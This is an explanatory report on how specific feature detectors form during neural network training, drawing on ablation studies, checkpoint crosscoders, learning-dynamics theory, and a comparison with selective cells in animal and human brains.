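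*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing some selective units made the network worse on their own category but better on others, for a net gain. This is probably because categories compete to be the network's answer, so a unit that promotes one category also causes some mistakes on the others. The network could therefore be using such a unit even if removing it produces a net gain.

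Other results conflict. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) lists studies in which removing selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones, and another in which the damage sometimes fell on a class other than the one the unit preferred. It attributes the conflict to the use of single-unit ablation, which can only show whether a trained network depends on a unit. A network might do equally well if it had never learned selective units.

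Researchers have tested whether selectivity matters for performance by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) summarises the result as showing that selectivity is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance. In its own experiments, removing class-selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs of training than later, so a test on a finished network can understate how much the network once depended on them.

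## How do specific detectors arise in training?

Training may produce a detector found in a finished network, or the detector may come from the network's random initial weights. The second possibility is serious for conjunctions, because a layer with dense random weights already makes conjunctions readable.

### Conjunctions in an untrained layer

Hänni and colleagues prove this result using ReLU neurons with no biases and normally distributed weights. One can read "A and B" from these neurons by splitting them into those whose weights on A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs, then subtracting the second group's average output from the first's. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is on, the averages are as follows.

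| Features on | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only A is on, the weight on B has no effect on a neuron's output, so the same-sign and opposite-sign neurons have the same average output. When both are on, the two weights partly cancel in the opposite-sign neurons, so the averages differ. Multiplying the difference by 2.1 gives an AND. Chance differences between the groups leave an error of about 0.03 in a layer of 10,000 neurons, and the error shrinks with the square root of the layer's width. The same 10,000 neurons can be used to compute the AND of every pair among 1,000 features, although a few pairs will have larger errors.

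As in Newgas's dense networks, no single neuron here detects "A and B". A probe learns to read the conjunction from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the network's own training built the conjunction, or that any later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues think such conjunctions could explain why, as Marks observed in 2024, probes can read arbitrary exclusive ORs of concepts from language models. An exclusive OR equals A + B − 2 × (A and B), so a weighted sum can read it wherever it can read A, B and their conjunction. To check whether training built a conjunction, you can train the same kind of probe on the network with its starting weights and compare the two probes' accuracy.

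A later neuron can use the conjunction only if training gives that neuron weights that pick the conjunction out of the random mixture. Training will do this only if those weights improve the network's predictions.

### What a detector is worth

A language model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Reducing the loss by 2 nats makes p about 7.4 times as large, and reducing it by 0.05 nats raises p by about 5%. A detector's value is roughly the share of tokens on which it fires times the average loss reduction on those tokens.

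| Detector | Fires on | Saves when it fires | Gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1 token in 100,000 | 2 nats | 0.00002 nats |
| Broad | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.05 nats | 0.00005 nats |

The broad detector helps 2.5 times as much in total as the specific one, even though it hardly helps on any one token. If a layer had room for only one of them, training should favour the broad one.

False alarms make a detector less useful, but narrowing it doesn't always help. Suppose the specific detector also fires wrongly on 9 tokens in 100,000, raising the loss by 0.1 nats each time. Its gain falls to 0.000011. A higher threshold that removes every false alarm but misses half of the targets would leave a gain of 0.00001, which is slightly worse. If each false alarm raises the loss by 0.2 nats instead, the original detector gains only 0.000002, and the higher threshold is much better.

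Layers don't have a fixed number of places, since features can share dimensions, as in the toy models of superposition. Shi and colleagues give a formula for how much of the space a feature gets to itself:

capacity of feature i = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the feature's direction, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions have 0.4 each, for a total of 2. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so once it reaches that limit, a new feature can gain capacity only if others lose some. A detector for a rare conjunction therefore has to reduce the loss by more than its interference with other features increases it.

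The gain from a detector also depends on what the network has already learned. If the broad detector saves 0.5 of the 2 nats on the rare tokens, the specific one lowers the loss by only 0.000015 nats when the network learns it second. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills in whatever order reduces the loss fastest, and that many small steps add up to a smooth loss curve. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, point out that this account usually treats the skills as independent. But a conjunction depends on its parts, so a detector for wheels below windows doesn't lower the loss until the network can detect wheels and windows.

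### Why broad distinctions can come first

The best-known theory of the order of learning comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). The paper analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU. Such a network learns the correlations between inputs and outputs as separate patterns, called modes, each with its own strength s.

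Consider a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with seven properties among them. All four grow, the canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals). The mode for what all four items share has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The mode that separates animals from plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have a strength of 1.

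With two layers of weights, the learned amount a of each mode grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a appears because the two layers depend on each other. While both weights are tiny, changing either one barely affects the output, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Starting from a = 0.001, the network has learned the following share of each mode.

| Time | Shared by all | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon |
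|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The stages come from depth. With a single layer of weights, the rate would be s − a, and the network would learn every mode equally fast in percentage terms. Barez and colleagues describe the same process as movement between saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but some direction still leads down. The network stays near one saddle point for a while, then moves down to the next as it learns a new mode.

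The network learns stronger modes first, and broad modes are strong in this example only because they account for more of the data. If the canary and the salmon each had ten properties of their own instead of one, the mode that separates them would have a strength of 3.16, higher than the 1.73 of the mode that separates animals from plants in the original example.

A linear network also can't compute an AND, so the theory explains when a network learns a distinction but not how it builds a conjunction. Saxe and colleagues wrote that the phenomena it captures are only a small part of semantic cognition. Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge*, set out to apply the theory to transformers. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on an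 artificial grammar, in which categories of 40 tokens contain categories of 20, which contain categories of 10. It concludes that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns, as the theory would suggest, though the model was very small and the data very tidy.

### What checkpoints of language models contain

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. To compare them, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share one set of latents, but each latent has a separate output direction for each checkpoint. If a latent's direction has near-zero length at a checkpoint, the feature it represents is absent there.

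Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Early in training, the models learn little besides how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. This knowledge is very broad, since token frequency gives the same prediction in every context. The loss falls quickly towards the lowest value that can be reached with these statistics alone.

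Most features start to form only around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some latents exist from the random initialisation and respond to specific tokens, like the single-word latents that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks. These weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Ge and colleagues also added up the capacities of all the latents, using a formula equivalent to the one above. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the network compressing its initial features to make room for new ones, which is what we would expect if features compete for capacity.

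After the turning point, features that depend on the previous token come first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which fire on the second A in text of the form "A B … A" and help predict B, mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as do features that depend on the wider context. This order makes sense, since the usual mechanism for induction relies on information about previous tokens. Across 100 randomly chosen features, however, the correlation between a feature's complexity, as rated by another language model, and the time of its peak strength was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

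Ge and colleagues also traced how the smaller model learns to choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns appeared first, including one specialised for plural subjects. Latents that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the last word of that phrase, came later. Removing a few dozen latents was enough to disrupt the behaviour at checkpoints throughout training.

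### From single words to grammar

Other checkpoint studies find that features seem to develop in the reverse order, from specific to broad. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) looked for the latents that matter most to subject-verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. After a billion tokens of training, important latents in the Pythia model included one for the word piece "-ans" and one for the singular noun "woman". After four billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" or "bloggers". After 286 billion, they included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. The network kept reorganising its features even though accuracy on the agreement test had levelled off at around four billion tokens.

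In BLOOM, a multilingual model, a latent from an early checkpoint detects the main verb only in English. By later checkpoints, the model has latents that work across languages, including one for a boss that responds to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". The important features for different languages overlap most at the last checkpoint, though the overlap for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dips slightly at the middle checkpoint. Hindi and Arabic share much less, and most of what Hindi shares involves punctuation.

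*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports a similar sequence with a different method. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained a series of autoencoders on successive checkpoints, starting each from the previous one. Latents for single tokens were mostly present from the start, while latents for concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. For each latent, they took the 25 texts that activate it most in the finished model and measured how similar the activations for those texts were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with random texts. For concepts, this similarity rose smoothly.

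These results are consistent if we distinguish the different kinds of breadth. Each token enters the network with its own vector, so a single-token detector is very easy to build. A detector for plural nouns has to respond to hundreds of unrelated vectors, so the network must learn a disjunction. The plural-noun concept is therefore broader than the concept behind the "woman" latent, but also more complicated. Saxe and colleagues' theory concerns distinctions among items that start out equally unrelated, and it describes what the network's outputs get right, not how general its latents are. A network could well learn broad regularities in its predictions first while its internal detectors grow from single words into categories.

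The tools may exaggerate the contrast between early and late features. Bayazit and colleagues labelled their latents by hand and note that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied dictionaries for the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activations into token scores. A dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones, and separate dictionaries for each checkpoint needed far more active latents. A concept that seems missing early in training may therefore be present in a form that the later dictionary can't describe.

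### The order in which skills appear

Liu and colleagues avoid dictionaries altogether and test what the models can do. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 composite ones, such as doing that and then putting the result in capitals. Then they recorded when each of nine open models first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on strings, then logic and basic world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. (They report 45 pairs of models, although nine models form only 36.)

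Models usually succeeded at composite tasks after their components. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they build the composite skill from the component skills. If a composite task requires two independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it succeeds 64% of the time, so it will pass an 80% threshold later than its components even if the model has nothing new to learn. The consistency between models also disappeared when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score on the task.

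### When a counting curve forms and when it matters

Checkpoints of large models are usually too far apart in training to show a single mechanism forming. Chaudhari instead trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, 2026). The model learned to represent the number of characters in the line along a one-dimensional curve, comparable to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The curve emerged during a sudden change in training, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

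Chaudhari then removed the directions that carry the character count at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve formed and approached its final shape, the same ablation raised the loss and suppressed line-break predictions more and more. This is better evidence that the model uses the curve than the shape alone, since a curve could exist for a long time before the model uses it. Ablating only at the end of training would have shown that the curve matters, but not that its importance grew as it took shape.

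The weights behaved as they would when leaving a saddle point. Updates to the attention weights were confined to a few directions, and for a while the loss curved downwards in one direction. Smaller starting weights delayed the change, as they do in the linear theory. In the four-item example, dividing the starting value by ten delays the canary-salmon mode by about 1.15 units of time. Chaudhari's model is small and its task has only one line width, so we can't assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired its counting curve in the same way.

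A network's behaviour can change suddenly even when each of its parts changes gradually. Suppose the score of the line-break token, relative to its only competitor, rises steadily from −6 to 6. The token's probability rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, but most of that rise, from 12% to 88%, happens in the middle third, as the score goes from −2 to 2. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually developed induction behaviour and the sharp change came from their sum. Ge and colleagues also found both gradual and abrupt features in the Pythia models.

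Training can also undo a structure it has built. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) trained a small transformer to compare items that have a hidden ranking. Accuracy on the training examples reached its maximum almost at once. The network's representations of the items lined up in order of rank only later, and accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons rose at the same time. With further training under the same weight decay, both the ordering and the accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons declined. Because the ordering was degraded in the final network, the researchers analysed the checkpoint that generalised best.

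## Where does the comparison with the brain fail?

Much of the vocabulary for describing detectors in networks, including "tuning curve" and "sparse code", comes from neuroscience. Researchers also use findings about the brain to interpret networks, as when Gurnee and colleagues compare character-count latents to place cells. Some of these comparisons are sound, but most concern what a unit responds to, and they are much weaker for how the unit comes to respond that way.

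### What holds

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle. The voltage across such a cell's membrane rises with its total input, and when it crosses a threshold the cell fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels to other cells. *Power-Law Input-Output Transfer Functions Explain the Contrast-Response and Tuning Properties of Neurons* (Persi, Hansel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the voltage's tuning to angle is typically 1.5 times as wide as the spikes'. The threshold therefore narrows the tuning, much as a negative bias does for a ReLU neuron.

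This also happens outside the cortex. In *Transformation of Feature Selectivity From Membrane Potential to Spikes*, Shi, Jin and Cang (2018) recorded from cells in the mouse superior colliculus, a midbrain area that handles vision, and found that the cells' spikes were more selective for direction and orientation than their membrane voltage was.

A threshold can produce a conjunction in a real cell too. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports recordings from six fly brain cells that respond to both the direction the fly is facing and how fast it is turning. The cells' spikes depended strongly on the combination of direction and speed, while their voltage showed a much weaker interaction that was not statistically detectable. By the interaction test for conjunctions, the voltage looks close to a plain sum and the spikes look more like an AND.

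Edge detectors may reflect the structure of photographs more than any particular learning rule. In 1996, Olshausen and Field ran a sparse coding algorithm, which learned to rewrite patches of natural images as sums of a few patterns. As Fel and colleagues recount, the patterns it learned were short, oriented edges like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. This was a success for sparse coding and supported Barlow's older idea that the brain codes its input efficiently. But the first layer of InceptionV1 also contains oriented edge filters, although nobody trained that network to be sparse.

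The character-count latents resemble place cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain location, and boundary cells, which fire when it is at a certain distance from a wall. Like the latents, each cell covers a limited range, and together the cells cover the space. The latents' ranges also widen as the count rises, which Gurnee and colleagues note is common in biological perception of numbers. People and other animals find it easier to tell 5 dots from 10 than 45 from 50.

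The widening could have different causes in the network and the brain, because error can grow with the count in more than one way. If a network adds up many token lengths with independent errors, its error should grow with the square root of the count, so it would double between 40 and 160 characters. Perception of number usually follows Weber's law, in which error grows in proportion to the number, so the error would quadruple over the same range.

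### Broad information first

Neuroscientists use "coarse-to-fine" in three senses. In time, it means that broad information affects a cell's response before detail does. In spatial scale, it means that the brain analyses large shapes before small ones. In hierarchy, it means that cells in later brain areas respond to more specific things than the cells that send them input.

Most experiments on timing also concern spatial scale, because they vary the spatial frequency of an image. A pattern of stripes has a low spatial frequency if the stripes are wide and a high one if they are narrow. Skyberg, Tanabe and colleagues (2022), in *Coarse-to-fine processing drives the efficient coding of natural scenes*, showed rapid sequences of striped patterns to awake mice. Of 259 cells in the primary visual cortex, 195 had two peaks in their response. In 184 of these, the later peak favoured narrower stripes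 than the earlier one. Across all cells, the preferred spatial frequency roughly tripled on average within a few tens of milliseconds.

Natural scenes gave a similar result. Of 171 cells, 159 responded sooner to scenes with the fine detail removed than to scenes with the broad shapes removed. The difference averaged 24 milliseconds. Skyberg and colleagues think processing broad shapes before fine detail makes the code more efficient. Low spatial frequencies dominate natural scenes, so cells that respond to them tend to respond alike. In recordings from 629 cells, the share of variance explained by the strongest shared pattern of activity fell from 6.3% at 121 milliseconds to 3.3% at 165 milliseconds, which suggests that the cells' responses became less redundant.

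The shift was much weaker under anaesthesia, where it averaged 0.47 octaves instead of 1.63 (an octave is a doubling). Mice raised in darkness averaged 0.84 octaves, so the full effect depends on visual experience. The shift also occurs when mice move freely through a complex environment. *Visualizing and sonifying neurodata (ViSoND) for enhanced observation* reports that after each shift of gaze, cells that prefer low spatial frequencies tended to fire before those that prefer high ones.

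A similar delay occurs in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that deals with whole objects. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, recorded 266 cells in two macaque monkeys as they viewed filtered images. Using the cells' activity, a classifier could recognise the lowest band of spatial frequencies about 85 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the highest after about 97 milliseconds. Later in the response, the share of selective cells preferring the highest band rose from 16% to 47%, while the share preferring the lowest stayed near 40%. The journal eLife rated the findings useful but the evidence incomplete.

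Toosi and colleagues also tested several convolutional networks. These encoded spatial frequency more accurately than the monkeys' cells did, and low frequencies were again easier to read out. But in the monkeys, a group of cells that preferred high frequencies was best at distinguishing faces from other objects. The networks did not reproduce this link between a unit's frequency preference and the categories it encodes.

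The 12-millisecond delay has no counterpart in such a network. Each layer computes its output once, from the finished output of the layer below, so a neuron has a single response to an image and can't respond first to a blurred face and then to the eyelashes. Most language models also make one pass through their layers for each token. Diffusion models, which generate images, are an exception. They run many times on the same image, starting from noise, and usually settle the broad layout before the details.

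A network's depth is only partly equivalent to time in the brain. A circuit that feeds back into itself for ten steps performs the same arithmetic as ten layers with identical weights, but trained networks usually have different weights in every layer. In the vision transformer that recognised a Granny Smith apple, latents for green were active before any latent for the apple itself. But the early latents stay as they are while new ones appear, whereas in the mouse the same cell changes what it prefers.

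Spatial scale fails in a different way, because both systems go from small to large. An early neuron in a convolutional network sees only a few pixels, and a later one sees a large part of the image, so the network combines small details into large shapes. Cells in the visual cortex also respond to larger regions from one area to the next, even though broad information arrives first in time. Only the hierarchical sense, in which later stages respond to specific features that earlier stages don't, describes both systems well. *A strategy for mapping biophysical to abstract neuronal network models* explains that single inputs from the thalamus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex, have essentially no orientation tuning. Cells in the cortex do have it, just as InceptionV1 has car detectors that its early layers lack.

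In these experiments, "fine" also refers to fine detail in the image, whereas this report is about narrow tuning. A cell could respond first to a one-octave band at low spatial frequencies and then to a one-octave band at high ones, which would be a coarse-to-fine response, without becoming more specific. In monkeys, tuning for spatial frequency does seem to become more selective over time. In mice, *Dynamics of spatial frequency tuning in mouse visual cortex* found that the shift from low to high frequencies was not correlated with a clear increase in selectivity, and suggests that the connections behind the shift may differ considerably between the two species.

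### More cells than channels

The best-known biological circuits for making sparse detectors work by expansion. In the fruit fly, about 50 types of channel carry information about smells to the mushroom body, a learning centre with about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell takes input from about six channels, chosen roughly at random, and only a small share of the cells respond to any one odour.

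In a simplified model, each Kenyon cell has six inputs drawn at random from 50 channels and fires only if at least five of them are active. An odour that activates 20 channels then activates about 3.2% of the cells, or 63 of 2,000. If a second odour also activates 20 channels and shares 15 of them (75%) with the first, a cell that fires for the first odour has only about a 29% chance of firing for the second. The fly can therefore learn to avoid one odour with less risk of avoiding the other.

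A layer in superposition solves a similar problem differently. Six inputs can be chosen from 50 channels in about 15.9 million ways, and the fly leaves nearly all of these combinations undetected. The random-subset construction by Hänni and colleagues has to detect every pair of features, so each neuron serves many pairs. You learn little from one of its neurons until you average it with others, whereas a single Kenyon cell's response is already specific.

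The mushroom body and the MLP layer of a transformer both expand their input, and the MLP layer often has four times as many neurons as the vector it reads has coordinates. They differ in the number of features per neuron. In this respect, the mushroom body is more like a sparse autoencoder than the network the autoencoder describes, but the autoencoder's latents are part of a tool researchers use to study the network, not part of the network itself.

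The cerebellum, which helps control movement, expands its input on a much larger scale. Its granule cells make up more than half of the neurons in the human brain, and each has only about four inputs. Marr in 1969 and Albus in 1971 proposed that few of these cells are active at once, so that similar situations produce distinct patterns. Since 2017, however, imaging experiments in mice and zebrafish have found many granule cells active together. An expansion in the number of cells therefore does not prove that the code is sparse.

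### A cell that stays put

In 2005, Quian Quiroga, Fried and colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry and also to her written name. Researchers now often call cells like these concept cells.

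A concept cell exists whether or not anybody records it. An electrode can pick up several neighbouring cells, so software has to separate their spikes, but the cells exist independently of that software. A latent does depend on its dictionary, since a dictionary of another size might divide the same activations differently. No equivalent choice would turn one Aniston cell into separate cells for blonde hair, television and famous women.

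Networks do have physical units, since each neuron in an MLP layer has a value that anyone can read exactly. But many neurons are polysemantic, so they often aren't the units people want to explain. The brain has similar cells. Fel and colleagues point to work on "mixed selectivity", in which single cells respond to several quantities at once, and they describe neuroscience as having moved from studying single tuned cells towards patterns across whole populations.

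In another respect, the network is easier to study. Researchers can test an arithmetic latent on every sum of two numbers below 100, while Quian Quiroga's team could show a patient only a limited set of pictures in a session. Researchers who study networks can therefore find out far more thoroughly what a unit responds to, though they are less certain than neuroscientists that the unit is real.

### Noise, inhibition and cells of one sign

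A ReLU neuron with a fixed bias becomes more broadly tuned as its input gets stronger, but cells in the visual cortex mostly don't. Persi and colleagues report that in carnivores and rodents, the width of a cell's orientation tuning stays the same when image contrast changes, though this may be less true in primates.

Noise provides part of the explanation. The voltage of a real cell fluctuates constantly, so the cell sometimes fires even when its average voltage is below the threshold. If the average is one standard deviation below, the voltage is above the threshold about 16% of the time, and at two standard deviations about 2.3%. Averaged over time, the sharp threshold becomes a smooth curve, which researchers approximate by raising the input to a power n. If the input has a bell-shaped tuning curve of height c and width σ, where θ is the distance from the preferred angle, the output is

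(c · exp(−θ²/2σ²))ⁿ = cⁿ · exp(−nθ²/2σ²)

Raising a bell curve of height c and width σ to the power n gives another bell curve, of width σ/√n. This width doesn't depend on c, so doubling the strength of the input makes the response taller but not wider. An exponent of 2.25 would narrow the tuning by a factor of 1.5, which is typical of real cells, and the simulated inhibitory cells of Persi and colleagues had a fitted exponent of 2.35. A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so it can't use random variation to smooth a threshold.

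Cortical cells also affect one another in loops. Excitatory cells activate nearby inhibitory cells, which in turn inhibit them. In the model by Persi and colleagues, the strength of these inhibitory connections determined whether a cell's response kept rising with contrast, levelled off or fell. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the step that rescales each activation vector, which also limits responses to strong inputs. But each rescaling happens only once, and no separate cells react to the result.

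With few exceptions, a neuron in the brain either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them. An artificial neuron can have positive weights to some neurons and negative weights to others, so the car detector can easily have a negative weight from a unit for long rows of windows. In the cortex, the excitatory cell for rows of windows would have to excite an inhibitory cell, which would then inhibit the car cell. This takes an extra cell and a little more time, and it makes the inhibition less precise if the inhibitory cell receives input from many other cells. Newgas's dense solution to the AND problem, where every input has both positive and negative weights, would need many of these extra inhibitory cells.

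Neuroscientists still disagree about how much these loops contribute to orientation tuning. In feedforward models, a cortical cell gets its tuning mainly from the arrangement of its inputs from the thalamus. In recurrent models, connections within the cortex sharpen a weak initial preference. Persi and colleagues list problems with both. Recurrent models seem to conflict with recordings in which cortical input had at best a very weak effect on the width of the voltage tuning, and the original feedforward model couldn't explain why spikes are more narrowly tuned than the voltage at every contrast.

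*A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* calls the division between feedforward and recurrent theories highly oversimplified. In this model, only about 10% of the synaptic input to layer 4, which receives most of the thalamic fibres, comes from the thalamus, as recurrent theories predict. But the connections within the cortex are closer to the arrangement of excitation and inhibition that feedforward theories assume. For InceptionV1, the Circuits team could read the weights behind a curve detector directly. Nobody has the complete equivalent of those weights for a cell in the visual cortex, so saying that the two work alike means comparing a circuit that researchers have largely read with one they still disagree about.

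### What a spike costs

After each spike, a cell spends energy to restore its electrical balance. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* shows that cells can become less specific when they save energy. In food-restricted mice, cells in the visual cortex used less energy and kept the same average firing rate, but their voltage became more variable. Researchers recorded from 33 cells in control mice and 28 in food-restricted mice while the awake animals watched moving stripes. The spikes' orientation tuning was 32% broader in the food-restricted mice, although the tuning of the voltage was unchanged.

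An example with invented numbers shows how variability alone could do this. Suppose the average voltage is 0.5 units below the threshold for the preferred orientation and 3 units below it for another. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1, the voltage is above the threshold 31% of the time for the preferred orientation and 0.13% of the time for the other. With a standard deviation of 1.5, these become 37% and 2.3%. The response to the other orientation grows about seventeenfold, while the response to the preferred one grows by about a fifth.

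Firing uses energy in a brain, but ordinary training does not penalize activity. The loss measures only the quality of the output, sometimes with a penalty on large weights, and an activation of 100 takes no more computation than an activation of 0. A network may still end up with sparse features, because features that are active together interfere with one another, but this interference causes errors in the output instead of using more energy. If a frequent feature is useful, there is no reason for training to suppress it. Some latents are active on more than half of all tokens, and a brain that kept a large share of its cells firing that often would use more energy.

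Researchers can add a penalty on feature activity, as in a sparse autoencoder. Olshausen and Field's algorithm also included this kind of penalty. The algorithm's agreement with the visual cortex therefore supports the idea that the cortex codes images sparsely, but it is weak evidence about a network trained without such a penalty.

### The biology is disputed too

Comparisons with the brain often assume that neuroscientists have settled how the biological side works, but they have not settled how the brain builds place cells. One attractive explanation is that a place cell adds up the signals from several grid cells and fires when the total passes a threshold. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a regular triangular pattern, with a different spacing for different groups of cells. Combining several spacings could make a place cell fire in only one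 place. Along a straight track, for example, three grid cells with spacings of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres that all peak at the start will not all peak together again for 600 centimetres. The addition circles in GPT-J work in a similar way, with several repeating signals together singling out one number.

The explanation predicts that place cells should lose their locations if grid cells lose their pattern. Koenig and colleagues tested this in rats in 2011. They used a local anaesthetic to silence the medial septum, a region that drives a rhythm in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The grid pattern vanished, but the place cells largely kept their spatial firing. Earlier studies of young rats had also found that place cells are present before regular grid cells mature. Grid cells may still contribute to place cells' spatial firing in normal conditions, but they can't be its only source.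 Boundary cells could provide some of the same information.

Researchers know which attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku add up token lengths to count characters, and roughly what each head contributes. The comparison with place cells covers only responses, so it gives no reason to expect similar circuits. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model's representations are in some ways unique to the constraints of the residual stream.

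The idea of a cell for a single concept is even more contentious. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told his students an invented story about a surgeon who removed every cell that responded to a patient's mother, and then went on to study "grandmother cells". For decades, people mostly used the term to mock anyone who believed in one cell per object. The Aniston cell revived the idea, but the team that found it argued for a sparse code, in which a cell responds to a few things rather than only one.

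There is a simple statistical reason to think that each cell responds to many things that nobody tested. If a patient knew 20,000 people, places and objects, and each cell responded to exactly one, a set of 100 pictures would include the right one for only 1 cell in 200. In the 2005 experiments, more than a tenth of the recorded units responded to at least one picture. The researchers chose some pictures to suit the patient's interests, which raises the odds, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate. The next day, the team recorded the Aniston cell again and found that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in the television series *Friends*.

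Cells in the monkey brain that respond to faces are usually less specific still. Even the most selective ones also respond, though less strongly, to many other faces. In 2017, Chang and Tsao found that each face cell's firing rate is roughly proportional to a face's position along one axis in a space of possible faces, so about 200 cells together can identify a face. This is much closer to coarse coding than to a detector for one person, and also closer to the picture of features as directions.

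### Why some researchers still use the comparison

The comparison has been a productive source of methods. Sparse autoencoders descend from Olshausen and Field's algorithm through several decades of work on dictionary learning. Fel and colleagues took the block structure of their method from earlier models of vision, which grouped several filters so that the group as a whole responded to an edge while the activity inside the group showed the edge's exact position. The method that found a single curve feature in InceptionV1 applies the same idea to networks.

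Neuroscientists also use networks as models of the brain, but a common test of these models doesn't measure what individual units respond to. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, as a person looks at pictures. Researchers then test whether a weighted sum of a network's units can predict each voxel's response. Suppose a brain area has one population of neurons for faces, with activity f, and another for places, with activity p, while a network has two units that compute f + p and f − p. Half the sum of the two units equals f, and half their difference equals p, so the network gets a perfect score although neither unit is selective for faces.

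Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, developed a measure that is sensitive to this difference. They split the brain responses of four people into 20 non-negative components, using a method that favours sparse ones, and did the same for several image networks. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how often the same component responded most strongly to both, and compared the results between the brain and each network.

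The components in the ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects, responded to faces, places, bodies, text and food. Those in the lateral stream responded to things such as social interactions and hand actions. With the usual measures, the networks seemed to match the ventral, lateral and dorsal streams almost equally well, although the brain uses these pathways for different purposes. With the new measure, the networks clearly matched the ventral stream best. This makes sense because they mostly learned to recognise objects in photographs.

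However, this method also infers its units rather than observing them directly. Each component is a pattern across many voxels, each containing a very large number of cells. Marvi and colleagues got similar results with 10 to 30 components, which is reassuring. But a method that favors sparse components could still make the brain look more neatly divided than it is, just as a penalty on active latents can make a network's features look narrower.

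Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared single latents with single voxels. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six vision models and used fMRI recordings from eight people looking at thousands of photographs. For each voxel, they found the latent with the most similar activity across the photographs. The highest similarity in any person was 0.76, but the average over all voxels and people was only 0.24. The latents that matched face-selective areas did respond to faces, and those that matched areas selective for scenes, bodies, words and food also responded to those categories.

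An average similarity of 0.24 is well above chance. With 9,000 photographs, even the best of 100,000 random latents would reach only about 0.05. A model trained to predict the voxels from a network's activations averaged 0.34, so a single latent achieves a fair part of what that model does. But at a similarity of 0.24, a latent accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a voxel's response. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise, which is considerable in fMRI.

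A more basic problem is that Mao and colleagues compared the latents' values before the ReLU. The latents aren't sparse until the ReLU sets most of them to zero. The matches therefore show that some directions in the network vary similarly to some voxels, but they don't test whether the brain and the network are specific to the same things.
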